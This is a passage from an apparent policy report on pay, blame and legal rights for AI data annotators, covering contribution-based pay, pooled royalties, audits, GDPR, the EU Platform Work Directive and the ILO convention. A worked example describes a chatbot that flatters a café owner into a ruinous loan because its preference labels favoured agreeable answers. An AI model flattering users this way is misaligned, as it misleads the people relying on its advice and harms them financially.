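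The formula also gives workers a reason to open extra accounts. If Ana submitted similar labels from a second account, three accounts would share the $60 for noticing missing costs, and each would get $20. Ana would collect $40 instead of $30, and Ben would lose $10. A vendor that adopted contribution pay would therefore have more reason to repeat identity checks, which could increase the surveillance workers face.

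Paying for agreement encourages people to hide minority views, and it can also make careful work unprofitable for those who hold them. Suppose an annotator who reads carefully would choose the critical answer 90% of the time, while the expert who checks her would choose it 10% of the time. They will agree on 18% of pairs if she reads every one and 50% if she guesses without reading, so a bonus for agreement would pay her more to guess.

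Liu, Wang and colleagues think an annotator and an expert are unlikely to disagree on most items, and they are probably right across a whole dataset. That much disagreement is more plausible on a single topic such as disability, where *DisaBench* found that annotators' own experience shaped their ratings. A client that set pay on such a topic by checking annotators' labels against one expert's could pay the best-informed annotators least.

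All of these schemes also let the client control the measure, because the client chooses the validation set and decides which batches of data to use. If the client in the example stopped caring about sales forecasts, Carla's measured contribution would drop to zero. If the client threw the whole batch away, all three workers' contributions would be zero, even though they did what it asked. The workers also could not check the calculation, because they don't have the model or each other's labels.

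The client also has a financial interest in the answer. If it pays a fixed amount for each point of measured improvement, a stricter test reduces its bill. It could benefit without cheating by choosing, among several reasonable tests, the one on which the data looks least useful.

### Base pay, pooled royalties and audited scores

The simplest way to limit the risk is to pay a guaranteed wage and add a modest bonus. The wage would cover all the time the vendor requires, including tests, training and waiting for tasks. Paying for this time could matter more than any score. If Outlier had paid John his starting rate for his 12 hours of training, he would have earned a third more without anyone having to measure the quality of his work.

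The bonus should depend on things the worker controls, such as accuracy on gold questions with clear answers, or self-consistency if the vendor compares people who handle similar items. It should not depend on the worker's influence on the finished model, because that varies with who else worked on the project and what the client did with the data. A bonus that rises with measured quality would suit most workers better than an all-or-nothing one, since one unlucky mismatch would cost them a few dollars instead of the whole amount.

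Workers could still share in a model's success through a pooled royalty. The client would put a fixed percentage of revenue into a fund and divide it among workers in proportion to their hours. It could not save money by giving anyone a lower score, because it would owe the same total. Since shares would depend only on hours, it would not need to score individual workers.

Pooling royalties across projects would spread the risk further. If only one of ten equal-sized projects earned royalties, and these came to $10,000 for each of its workers, a fund shared by all ten projects would pay every worker $1,000. Without the shared fund, nine in ten workers would get nothing.

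Pooling weakens the incentive to work carefully. A careless annotator would receive as much per hour as a careful one, and in a fund with 100,000 members, an annotator's own effort would have almost no effect on her payment. The royalty would give workers a share of the gains, but the wage, the bonus and ordinary checks on the work would have to maintain quality. An annotator whose labels were exceptionally valuable would also earn less than under Data Shapley, at least if the client could measure her contribution accurately.

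A client that still wanted to pay by contribution could have an independent auditor check the scores. The client would give the auditor the validation set before work began, to prevent workers from tailoring their labels to it and the client from later replacing it with one that lowered its bill. The auditor would recalculate a sample of the scores, repeat the training to see whether the ranking of workers stayed the same, and hear complaints from workers who disputed their scores. Each extra training run would cost money, so for many projects the audit might cost more than the bonuses.

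An audit can confirm that the client calculated a score as it promised, but that doesn't make the score a fair price for someone's work. Ana's pay would still fall from $60 to $30 on the day the vendor hired Ben, even though the calculation was correct.

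## Who is answerable when a trained behavior causes harm

Suppose the café owner from the earlier example borrows $40,000 because a chatbot praised her business plan. The plan left out the rent, and the café closes within a year. Engineers find that the chatbot flatters users because of its preference labels. The labels came from 1,000 annotators, who each compared 100 pairs of answers and chose the more agreeable one 55% of the time. In practice, the cause of such a fault is often less clear. Blank and colleagues, for example, traced sycophancy to the AI models that had written the answers. If the labels are the cause, as assumed here, the question is who should answer for them.

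The client, the vendor and the annotators each made some of the decisions. The client told annotators in its written instructions to reward a supportive tone, chose the validation set, mixed the labels with other data and released the model. The vendor trained the annotators and set their pace and pay. Each annotator made 100 choices between two answers.

### Causing, knowing and being able to do otherwise

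According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts of blame hold a person responsible only if they helped to cause the outcome, could have known what might follow, and were free to act differently.

Under a common test of causation, a person's act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If one annotator had never joined the project, the others would still have favored agreeable answers, and the chatbot would still have praised the plan. The agreeable share would have fallen below half only if 91 annotators had reversed every agreeable choice they made. By this test, no single annotator caused the flattery, although the annotators as a group did.

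The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because if it cleared one person, it would clear everyone. He would count an act as a cause if, without the other acts that were enough to produce the outcome, that act would have been necessary. An annotator's agreeable labels could pass this looser test, because they might have decided the outcome in a closer case.

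But Thompson adds that one contributor among many is not necessarily the main cause, let alone responsible for the whole outcome. Singling someone out also requires judging what she was supposed to do. An oil executive who neglects a duty may deserve more blame for a spill than the workers on the rig, even if their actions contributed more to it. An annotator who rewarded a supportive tone was doing what the client had asked, and the client's one line of instructions reached all 1,000 annotators.

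The annotators also knew less than the client, which knew what the model was for and could test it before release. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, report that data workers often do not know which systems they are helping to train. Someone who thinks she is rating the tone of a writing assistant cannot foresee that a stranger will borrow money on the model's advice.

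Thompson does not accept ignorance as an excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. A manager can be answerable for a mistake she did not exactly foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Researchers had spent years studying flattery in models trained on human preferences, so a client in 2026 had little reason to be surprised by it. A vendor that gives annotators two minutes to compare comments on a ten-page plan should expect them to judge by tone.

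Each annotator was free to choose the critical answer, but a reviewer applying the instructions might have marked it wrong, and she could lose her account after enough such marks. Thompson discusses limited choices using Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for his choice, but anyone judging him has to consider what else he could realistically have done. An annotator could follow the instructions, skip the item, or give the critical answer and risk her income. Skipping was much easier for someone with another job than for someone like Olivia in Venezuela, who had no other income.

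The client would have done better to rewrite the instructions and buy new labels. At the prices Lambert gives, 100,000 pairs would have cost at least $100,000. A large developer could have afforded that, though relabeling might have delayed the release.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the flattery case is fragmented. The client is answerable for what the instructions rewarded and for releasing the model, the vendor for any haste it imposed, and an annotator for labels she made carelessly or against the instructions. These shares may still seem small compared with the harm. Thompson points out that the damage a large organization does can exceed what its members could reasonably answer for, even together.

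Machine learning adds more people to the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for harm that many contributed to. Helen Nissenbaum applied this problem to computing in 1996 and returned to it with colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). One group defines the task and hands it to another, which chooses a type of model. Others train many versions and pick the best, and still others monitor it in use. A bias in the data can grow when someone selects a model by a measure that happens to favor that bias.

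Cooper and colleagues also describe three ways for companies to avoid blame even when their role is clear. A client could call flattery an unavoidable flaw of language models, speak as if the model had decided to flatter, or rely on terms of use that disclaim liability. The researchers consider tracing harm through the many people involved a solvable technical problem. The error rates of current methods show that it is far from solved for individual workers, and even a perfect method would establish only causation.

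### How far a client can shape a preference

The client might reply that it only asked people what they preferred. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how much those who collect people's preferences can change them.

Participants learned a simple driving game in which each move subtracted one point, a coin earned one point and reaching the destination earned 50. They then saw pairs of short routes and chose the one they preferred from each pair. A person can judge a route by the points the car collects or by how close the driving comes to the best possible. These two standards can conflict, because a car may pick up coins while heading the wrong way.

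The researchers taught ten people to judge by points and another ten to judge by the quality of the driving. A control group of ten learned neither standard. Each person labeled 50 pairs, and both kinds of training clearly moved the labels towards the standard taught. All three groups had learned the same scoring rules, so the labels differed because of how people had learned to compare routes.

Training did not always carry over to new material. When people trained on the driving game and then labeled routes in a space game, the points standard still influenced them but the driving standard did not. The researchers suspect that learning the harder standard and then a new game tired people out.

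Changing only the question had a weaker effect. In groups of nine, some people saw "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift, and it was small. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, one reworded question moved people significantly towards a standard the researchers had not intended. A client could therefore change its labels by accident when it rewords a question.

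The experiments had small groups judge routes in a game and did not involve flattery or chatbot answers, but they still weaken the client's reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training annotators to get more useful labels, and a client that does so cannot treat the labels as opinions it had no part in. The results give less support to an annotator who blames a single badly worded question, since rewording alone did little.

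### When the nearest person takes the blame

The people with the most control over a system do not always receive the most blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the public blamed a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

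During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the reading they used instead was misleading. A pipe that helped set off the accident had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, just as the annotators in the flattery case made the labels, but Elish objects that the blame stopped with the operators and missed the managers, designers and regulators.

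An annotator is an unlikely target now because hardly anyone outside the vendor knows who she is, but tracing could change that. Today, a reporter who asks why a chatbot praised a café that was bound to fail can blame only the company. If the company could reply that worker 4417's labels had the most harmful influence, the public might blame one worker's carelessness instead of a bad instruction, even if the company never named her.

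Elish expects such misplaced blame mainly right after a highly publicized accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could tell that it had malfunctioned only from patients' reports of pain. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and a newspaper headline blamed a "computer mistake".

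Like the Therac-25 operators, annotators cannot see the harm their work contributes to. They may avoid becoming scapegoats if, as in that case, the investigation comes before the publicity. A client could therefore keep worker-level scores out of its public statements until an independent reviewer has examined its instructions to annotators and its decision to release the model.

Elish writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She does not claim that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone.

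### Annotator bias or the client's power

Searching for biased annotators can draw attention away from the client. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) criticize research that treats workers' personal views as a main source of bad data. They argue that this research rests on three doubtful assumptions: that data should match a single truth, that workers are free to depart from it, and that their own judgment makes the data worse. In practice, workers apply categories that managers and clients have chosen, and they risk a ban if they refuse. Melba, a retired Venezuelan whose pension is worth about $1 a month, is one of the workers whose bias such research would try to correct.

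The paper opens with Facebook, whose software in 2015 rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as not "real" and canceled their accounts. Training the software on more Indigenous names might have reduced the errors, but it would not have settled who gets to decide what a real name is or whether Facebook needed a real-name rule. Similarly, a client could retrain every annotator who favored agreeable answers without asking who decided that a good answer should sound supportive.

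A client that blames annotator bias will filter or correct the annotators, while one that accepts the argument about power will examine its own categories, deadlines and instructions. Miceli and colleagues want clients to be considered co-designers of the data, because they specify what they need and often clean or relabel the results.

Their paper is a commentary, not a systematic review, and its argument is strongest when the client has fixed the right answer in advance. Preference labels depend more on the annotator's own judgment. People can also have harmful preferences without pressure from a client. LMArena's visitors, for example, tended to vote against refusals although no client had told them to. If annotators at several vendors favored flattery under neutral instructions, their own tastes would explain this better than the client's power.

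Even then, the annotators would not have decided what to do with those tastes. Movva and colleagues could improve their model's safety by reversing 1,000 labels, and a client can do the same. The client is responsible for training on a preference it could have detected, even if it didn't create that preference.

### What a worker answers for herself

Workers are responsible for some acts themselves. An annotator who secretly favors one company to distort a model causes the distortion, knows what she is doing and could stop. A person who rents out an account knows that the vendor is mistaken about who is doing the work. Thompson warns against holding only organizations responsible, because that either blames all their members equally or excuses them all. It also weakens people's incentive to behave well. Honest annotators also have reason to object to fraud, because vendors respond to it by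 monitoring everyone.

Responsibility is less clear when workers submit answers written by a chatbot. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen. They earned about $0.10 a post and had to check 40 an hour, which left 90 seconds for each, even on complicated subjects such as politics or devastating floods. Under pressure and without adequate guidelines, they often asked ChatGPT for help.

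A worker who secretly uses a chatbot when the vendor forbids it can answer for the deception. But a vendor that demands a fact check every 90 seconds should expect shortcuts, and it can answer for setting that pace. If the vendor replaces the worker and keeps the target, the next person will face the same pressure.

Experts seem to have a stronger duty to answer for their labels. Doctors are responsible for the prescriptions they sign, so a doctor who approves a chatbot's advice on doses should arguably be responsible for that too. If she approves a dose that any competent doctor would recognize as dangerous, she has failed a standard she knew, and working under a code instead of her name does not excuse her.

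A doctor who picks the better of two chatbot answers vouches for much less than one who signs a prescription. A prescribing doctor can examine the patient, choose the drug or refuse to prescribe. A doctor comparing answers may choose A only because B is more dangerous, so her label does not certify that A is safe, and the client should not treat it as if it did. A client that wants a doctor's approval has to ask for it directly, tell her how people will use the model, give her enough time and let her reject both answers.

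### What contracts and secrecy do to responsibility

Who has to answer also depends on the contracts and relations between these parties. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 study by Silva for the Dutch research group SOMO, maps the vendors that work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It draws on media reports, union statements and company publications, and identifies at least 30 vendors. Of these, 18 appear to supply Amazon, 15 Google and 15 Microsoft. The true numbers are probably higher, because clients rarely disclose which vendors they use.

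Silva did not compare the vendors' contracts clause by clause, so the study cannot show how common any particular term is. It does give one example of a dispute clause, reported by Intercept Brasil in 2024, in which a platform that Google used required workers to waive their right to collective legal action. If 1,000 annotators each lost $50 in pay because of the same faulty instruction, few would find it worthwhile to sue alone, even though their combined loss would be $50,000.

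Secrecy can also prevent a worker from defending herself. Dias reports that Appen tells workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups or chats. An annotator accused of favoring flattery would want to show the instruction calling for a supportive tone. But she might have lost access to it along with her account, and asking former colleagues for a copy could break the confidentiality rules.

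Silva reports that when data workers sued, Google and Meta denied being their employer and pointed to their vendors, but does not report what the clients' contracts say about liability. Du and Okolo similarly find that some companies avoid accountability because it is unclear who is responsible for working conditions. But who the employer is matters mainly for wages, dismissal and conditions. A client that employs none of the annotators can still be answerable for the instructions it wrote and the model it released.

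The vendor is badly placed to defend its workers against the client. Silva found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it was ending their contract, saying it wanted to be more efficient. The announcement came a year after American workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Appen then cut its costs by $13.5 million and its staff by at least 100. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client may find it safer to remove a few annotators than to tell the client its instructions were at fault.

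Some clients are also becoming part-owners of their vendors. Besides Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI, Silva counted at least nine data work companies with investment from one of the five clients. Scale AI told SOMO that it remains independent. Silva argues that clients will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for vendors they partly own.

### Tracing the fault upward

The records that connect a label to a worker can also connect it to an instruction. If the client has recorded which version of the instructions applied to each label, an engineer can add up the influence scores by version instead of by worker. These sums will have some of the same errors as the sums by worker.

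Suppose the client added the line about a supportive tone on 1 March, halfway through the project, and annotators chose the more agreeable answer 49% of the time before that date and 61% afterwards. A few bad workers could not have caused that rise. If 20 of the 1,000 annotators had begun to choose the agreeable answer every time, the overall share would have reached only 50%. If the share rose among nearly all the annotators in the same week, something they shared must have caused it.

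Something other than the new instruction might be the cause. The vendor could have shortened the time limit that week, or the client could have switched to a different model to write the answers. To find out, the client could randomly assign annotators to label similar pairs under the old and the new instructions, with everything else the same. With 500 labels from each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 percentage points. A difference near 12 points would show that the instruction was to blame, and that annotators who followed it had done nothing wrong.

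Investigators should then find out who at the client approved the new line and who decided to release the model, perhaps after seeing tests that revealed the flattery. Thompson thinks investigators too often fail to name such people. He criticizes the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assign individual blame, partly because this made its report less useful to later decision makers. But investigators should ask the same questions about the employee who wrote the line as about the annotators. She may have followed orders, or warned a manager who released the model anyway.

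Thompson proposes deciding in advance who must watch for faults in how an organization works. A client could name one person who approves every change to the instructions and must respond when annotators report a problem. If that person ignored warnings from several annotators that the word "supportive" was leading them to reward false praise, it would be clear who should explain the result.

The evidence is split between the client and the vendor. The client has the model, the influence scores, the validation set and the pre-release test results. The vendor has records of the time limits, the pay rules and the feedback given to annotators. An investigator would need all of this and pseudonymous worker IDs, but not workers' names.

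Thompson argues that overseers should be independent and well informed, but admits these aims conflict, because people often learn how an organization works from friends inside it. An outside auditor could hire engineers and former data workers who understand the process, as long as neither the client nor the vendor could end the auditor's funding. Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed by a system, or their representatives, should also be able to demand an explanation. The café owner could receive the auditor's findings without seeing anyone's labels.

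The parties would have to agree on the auditor's access to documentation before any harm occurred. Miceli and colleagues note that clients often treat this documentation as a trade secret or an optional expense, and that workers who fear a ban are unlikely to supply it themselves. An annotator would need only a dated copy of the instructions she worked under and a contract that allowed her to show it to the auditor.

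## Legal rights and proposals that limit tracing or give workers its benefits

Suppose a client ranks its annotators by worker-level score, and worker 4417, a freelancer who labels from her home in France, falls below the minimum. She can no longer log in, and the vendor does not pay the $140 it owes her for finished work. She would have wanted a warning, and now wants the reasons, a copy of the score and the labels behind it, a review by someone who can reverse the decision, a way to correct mistakes, and her money.

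The main laws that might help a data worker do not mention influence scores. Some are general rules on personal data, and legislators wrote the newer ones mainly with drivers and couriers in mind.

### Whether an influence score is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), by the law firm William Fry, compares this definition with proposed changes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice applied an older law with much the same definition to the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. An annotator's labels resemble the answers, and a worker-level score resembles the comments because it judges her work and affects her future. She could therefore very probably demand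 a copy of the score from a vendor that held it, since the vendor can match the code 4417 to her account.

An annotator's claim against the client is weaker, because the client may know her only by a code. In September 2025 the same court ruled that coded data is not automatically personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Keeping names separate from codes protects her from the client but also makes it harder for her to demand anything from the client.

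The right to correct personal data has limits too. The court said Nowak could not use it to fix wrong answers after the exam, but that it would apply if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts. By the same reasoning, worker 4417 could demand a correction if the log listed a colleague's labels as hers, but not because she disagreed with the client about which answer was better.

### When a score counts as an automated decision

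Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

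In the closest enforcement case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, with no human involvement. A vendor that automatically locked out annotators whose worker-level scores fell below a minimum would risk the same finding, because that minimum works much like Uber's minimum rating for drivers. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

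The case also shows that this remedy is slow. CNIL received the complaint in 2020, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The fine does not go to the drivers, who would have to claim compensation separately. A similar fine might protect future annotators, but it would not get worker 4417 her $140.

A vendor might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every deactivation. That may not be enough if the employee just follows the score. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to accept or refuse customers. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. If a vendor nearly always removed the annotators whom a client scored badly, the client might therefore have made the decision. No court is known to have applied this reasoning to data work.

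The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, may soon change these rights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *European Union’s Digital Omnibus Package, Part II* (2025), it would narrow the definition of personal data and relax the limits on automated decisions. It could also restrict access requests to data protection purposes, which would exclude requests that workers make to support an employment claim. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, but as of October 2026 they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The limit on access requests could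 hurt data workers most, because they have already used such requests to gather evidence about their jobs.

### What five content moderators obtained

Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, helped five people request their files from former employers. Three in Kenya had worked for Teleperformance and two in Nigeria for Sama. Both are outsourcing firms that serve large technology companies, and Sama also labels data. Each worker first asked the company to confirm that it held data about them, then sent a detailed list of what they wanted. They followed up as many as three times if something was missing. The process ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The study does not give the total number of requests.

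Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. They released documents after the workers pointed out that Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands. Four workers received a contract or an appointment letter, and the two from Sama also received the secrecy agreements they had signed. The companies had not given them copies when they were hired. The fifth worker never received a contract. Following up produced more information for only one worker, whose secrecy agreement had arrived missing a page with 8 of its 17 clauses.

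The secrecy agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, and lasted five years after a worker left. The contracts made up to 20% of monthly pay depend on targets they did not specify. One Sama worker's review gave both a performance rating of 0 and a raise, while the other worker's rating was missing. Teleperformance said it had deleted appraisals and system logs, and that it does this 12 or 20 months after someone leaves. An annotator who learned late that a client blamed her for a fault could find that the evidence in her favor had been deleted.

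Teleperformance also made workers use an online form that could not handle requests for access and for portable data at the same time. It sent one worker a broken link. It directed all three workers to payslips behind a login, but two no longer had a login and the third could not download the payslips. The researchers doubt that workers without legal support would have got past these obstacles.

Five cases show that the method can work, but not how often. The workers were employed moderators rather than freelance annotators, and they asked for their files, not for an explanation of an automated decision. No regulator or court decided whether the GDPR applied. The regulation mainly covers processing connected with a company's establishment in the EU, and certain processing about people who are in the EU. That is narrower than the reading of Tighanimine and colleagues, who argue that it covers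 any organization whose data flows into or out of the EU. A Kenyan annotator whose vendor has no European office would have a much weaker claim than these five workers did.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

People who work in the EU should soon have more specific rights under the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers platforms, wherever they are based, that organize paid work at a client's request, online or on site, using automated monitoring or decisions. This appears to include a vendor like Outlier, but may not include an outsourcing firm whose managers assign work to employees in an office. The directive's rules on algorithms protect freelancers as well as employees.

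The directive does not forbid scoring, but it limits the data a platform may use for it. Platforms may not use automated systems to collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, or to process data about private conversations. Screen recording that captures a worker's messages would therefore be hard to justify. Platforms also may not identify a worker by searching a database of faces, although a vendor could argue that comparing a worker's selfie with their own ID photo is still legal. Nor may they use personal data to infer political opinions or religious beliefs, which an annotator's preferences might well reveal. A vendor could still study differences between groups, but could not infer an individual worker's religion from their answers.

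A platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, what it monitors, including any evaluations by clients. It must also describe the main factors in its automated decisions, their relative importance, and the grounds on which it may close a worker's account or refuse to pay. It has to tell workers about changes in advance, so a vendor would legally have to inform them before adding influence scores to its existing metrics.

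If the score led the platform to deactivate Worker 4417's account, a person would have to make the decision. The GDPR allows some fully automated decisions if a person is available afterwards, but the directive does not allow them for closing an account. She would get written reasons by the day the decision took effect, and a contact person with the authority to discuss it. She could ask for a review, and the platform would have to reply within two weeks. If the decision had infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, compensate her. The directive would also let her take her ratings with her.

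None of this guarantees an accurate decision. The test in the earlier example flagged 65 annotators, 49 of whom had no bias. An employee could read all the scores in an hour, approve every deactivation and write each annotator a letter citing "harmful influence on the model". The directive requires the people who oversee these systems to have training and the power to overrule them, but it does not set a standard of proof. A useful statement of reasons would identify the labels that most affected the score and the instructions that applied when the worker made them. It would also describe the validation set and report whether the score stayed the same when the client repeated the training.

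The directive also presumes that a person is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. This could matter more to worker 4417 than any explanation, since employees can claim the minimum wage and national protection against dismissal. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

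Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel to talk to each other (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Representatives can see patterns that individual workers cannot. For example, if 40 annotators lost their accounts in the week after the client rewrote its instructions, the new instructions would be a more likely cause than all 40 suddenly becoming careless.

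Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four did so in time, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as countries that had done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries complied on time"). France was still drafting its law. Germany had published no draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Czech government plans to bring in the main rules on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform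 Work Directive* (2026).

On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late states to court, and in 2025 Germany was fined €34 million for delays in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. But a worker normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has passed a law implementing it. Of the four countries where noyb filed complaints for Outlier workers, only Italy had passed one by the deadline. Worker 4417, in France, would have to rely on the GDPR and French law.

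### The ILO's new convention

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. De Stefano's *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers online work and freelancers, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty affects.

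Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), platforms must tell workers before hiring them that automated systems will monitor, evaluate or make decisions about them. If such a system decides to withhold pay or close an account, the worker can request a written explanation and a review, with "appropriate human involvement". The convention thus lets software close an account and involves a person afterwards if the worker asks, whereas the EU directive requires a person to make that decision.

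The protection this gives depends on what counts as a review. De Stefano argues that a review must involve a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision, because software that repeated the calculation would reach the same result. He also reads the ban on deactivation for "unlawful grounds" as covering arbitrary decisions. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may well read both provisions more narrowly. Spokespersons for the two sides settled several of these articles in private, so courts will find little record of what the wording was meant to cover.

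The duty to inform workers is also weak. Bot Populi, a site on digital policy, points out that the convention does not require platforms to disclose a system's objectives, the kinds of data it uses or the role people play in it. A vendor could comply by telling annotators that software evaluates their labels, without mentioning the client's model or the validation set. The convention also directs states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

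The convention will bind only the countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it could not take effect before June 2027. Countries that ratify it can still exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions.

### Kenya, the UK and the United States

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 includes a version of the European rule on automated decisions. A company that makes a serious decision about someone by software alone must notify that person in writing, and the person can ask the company to reconsider. The act also covers companies abroad that process data about people in Kenya, so in principle it protects a Kenyan annotator on an American platform. Tighanimine and colleagues still consider African workers largely unprotected, because local laws do not directly address workers' data.

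In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to pursue cases against Meta in Kenya, although a contractor had hired them. But a bill introduced in the Kenyan Senate that year would make the outsourcing firm, rather than its client, answerable for workers' claims.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 gave companies more freedom to make automated decisions while keeping the right to human intervention. The United States has no general federal law that entitles freelancers to know why they were deactivated. Rules from California's privacy regulator cover freelancers as well as employees, but apply only to larger businesses, state residents, and software that fully or largely replaces human judgment.

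| Law | Reasons | Role of a person | Lost pay | Usable against a vendor in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The logic of an automated decision, on request | Steps in afterwards, on request | Compensation claim | Yes, if the vendor has a relevant EU office or the worker is in the EU |
| Platform Work Directive | In writing, by the day the decision takes effect | Must make the decision | Written reasons; correction or compensation if the decision infringed her rights | Only where the state has passed its law |
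| ILO convention | In writing, on request | Takes part in the explanation and review | Review of an automated refusal to pay | No |
| Kenya's Data Protection Act | Notice that software made the decision | Reconsiders, on request | Compensation claim | Yes |
| UK data protection law | Information about the decision | Steps in afterwards, on request | Compensation claim | Yes |
| California's privacy rules | How the software reached its result, on request | Hears an appeal, unless the worker can opt out | No specific right | From January 2027 |

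These laws help least with lost pay. They mostly help a worker prove that a company mishandled her data, and she might still have to sue for the $140 under her contract. De Stefano notes that claims this small are rarely worth pursuing in a foreign court, which is where many platforms' standard terms would require her to sue. Under the convention, the law of the country where she works should normally apply, but governments can make exceptions.

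### What unions and voluntary standards ask for

The most detailed union proposal on scoring is a draft convention that De Stefano wrote at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation. It would have required platforms to assess the impact of their automated systems, bargain with unions over them, and explain and review the systems' decisions. The final convention keeps the requirements for explanation and review but has no separate procedure for bargaining over algorithms. De Stefano argues that its call for "responsible use" implies such bargaining, because automated systems set pay, workload and discipline.

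Bargaining could suit influence scores better than a general law. A union and a vendor could agree that a bad score would lead only to a review of a random sample of the worker's labels, and that she would keep her access and pay during the review. Courts in many countries could enforce that agreement. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whose demands are less technical, cannot by itself make a vendor accept them.

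The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI developers, publishes guidelines that ask clients to pay more than the local living wage, try out a task before launching it, give workers tested instructions and set up a clear way to communicate. In 2022 it published an account of how DeepMind had adopted the guidelines. Following them could prevent disputes that start with a bad instruction, but an annotator cannot sue a client for ignoring them.

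Fairwork, a research project that rates employers and platforms, offers some evidence that outside pressure changes companies' behavior. It scores them on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and expects them to give workers a way to appeal management decisions. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Sama initially met none of Fairwork's thresholds. After talks with the researchers, the company introduced 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023. By the 2024/2025 evaluation, its score had dropped to 3.

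The rating probably contributed to the first improvement, because that improvement followed directly from the talks. The drop shows the weakness of a voluntary standard, whose only penalty for backsliding is a worse score. GIZ, the German development agency, also cannot regulate vendors, but it can publish research on data work and set conditions for projects it pays for.

### Employers' objections

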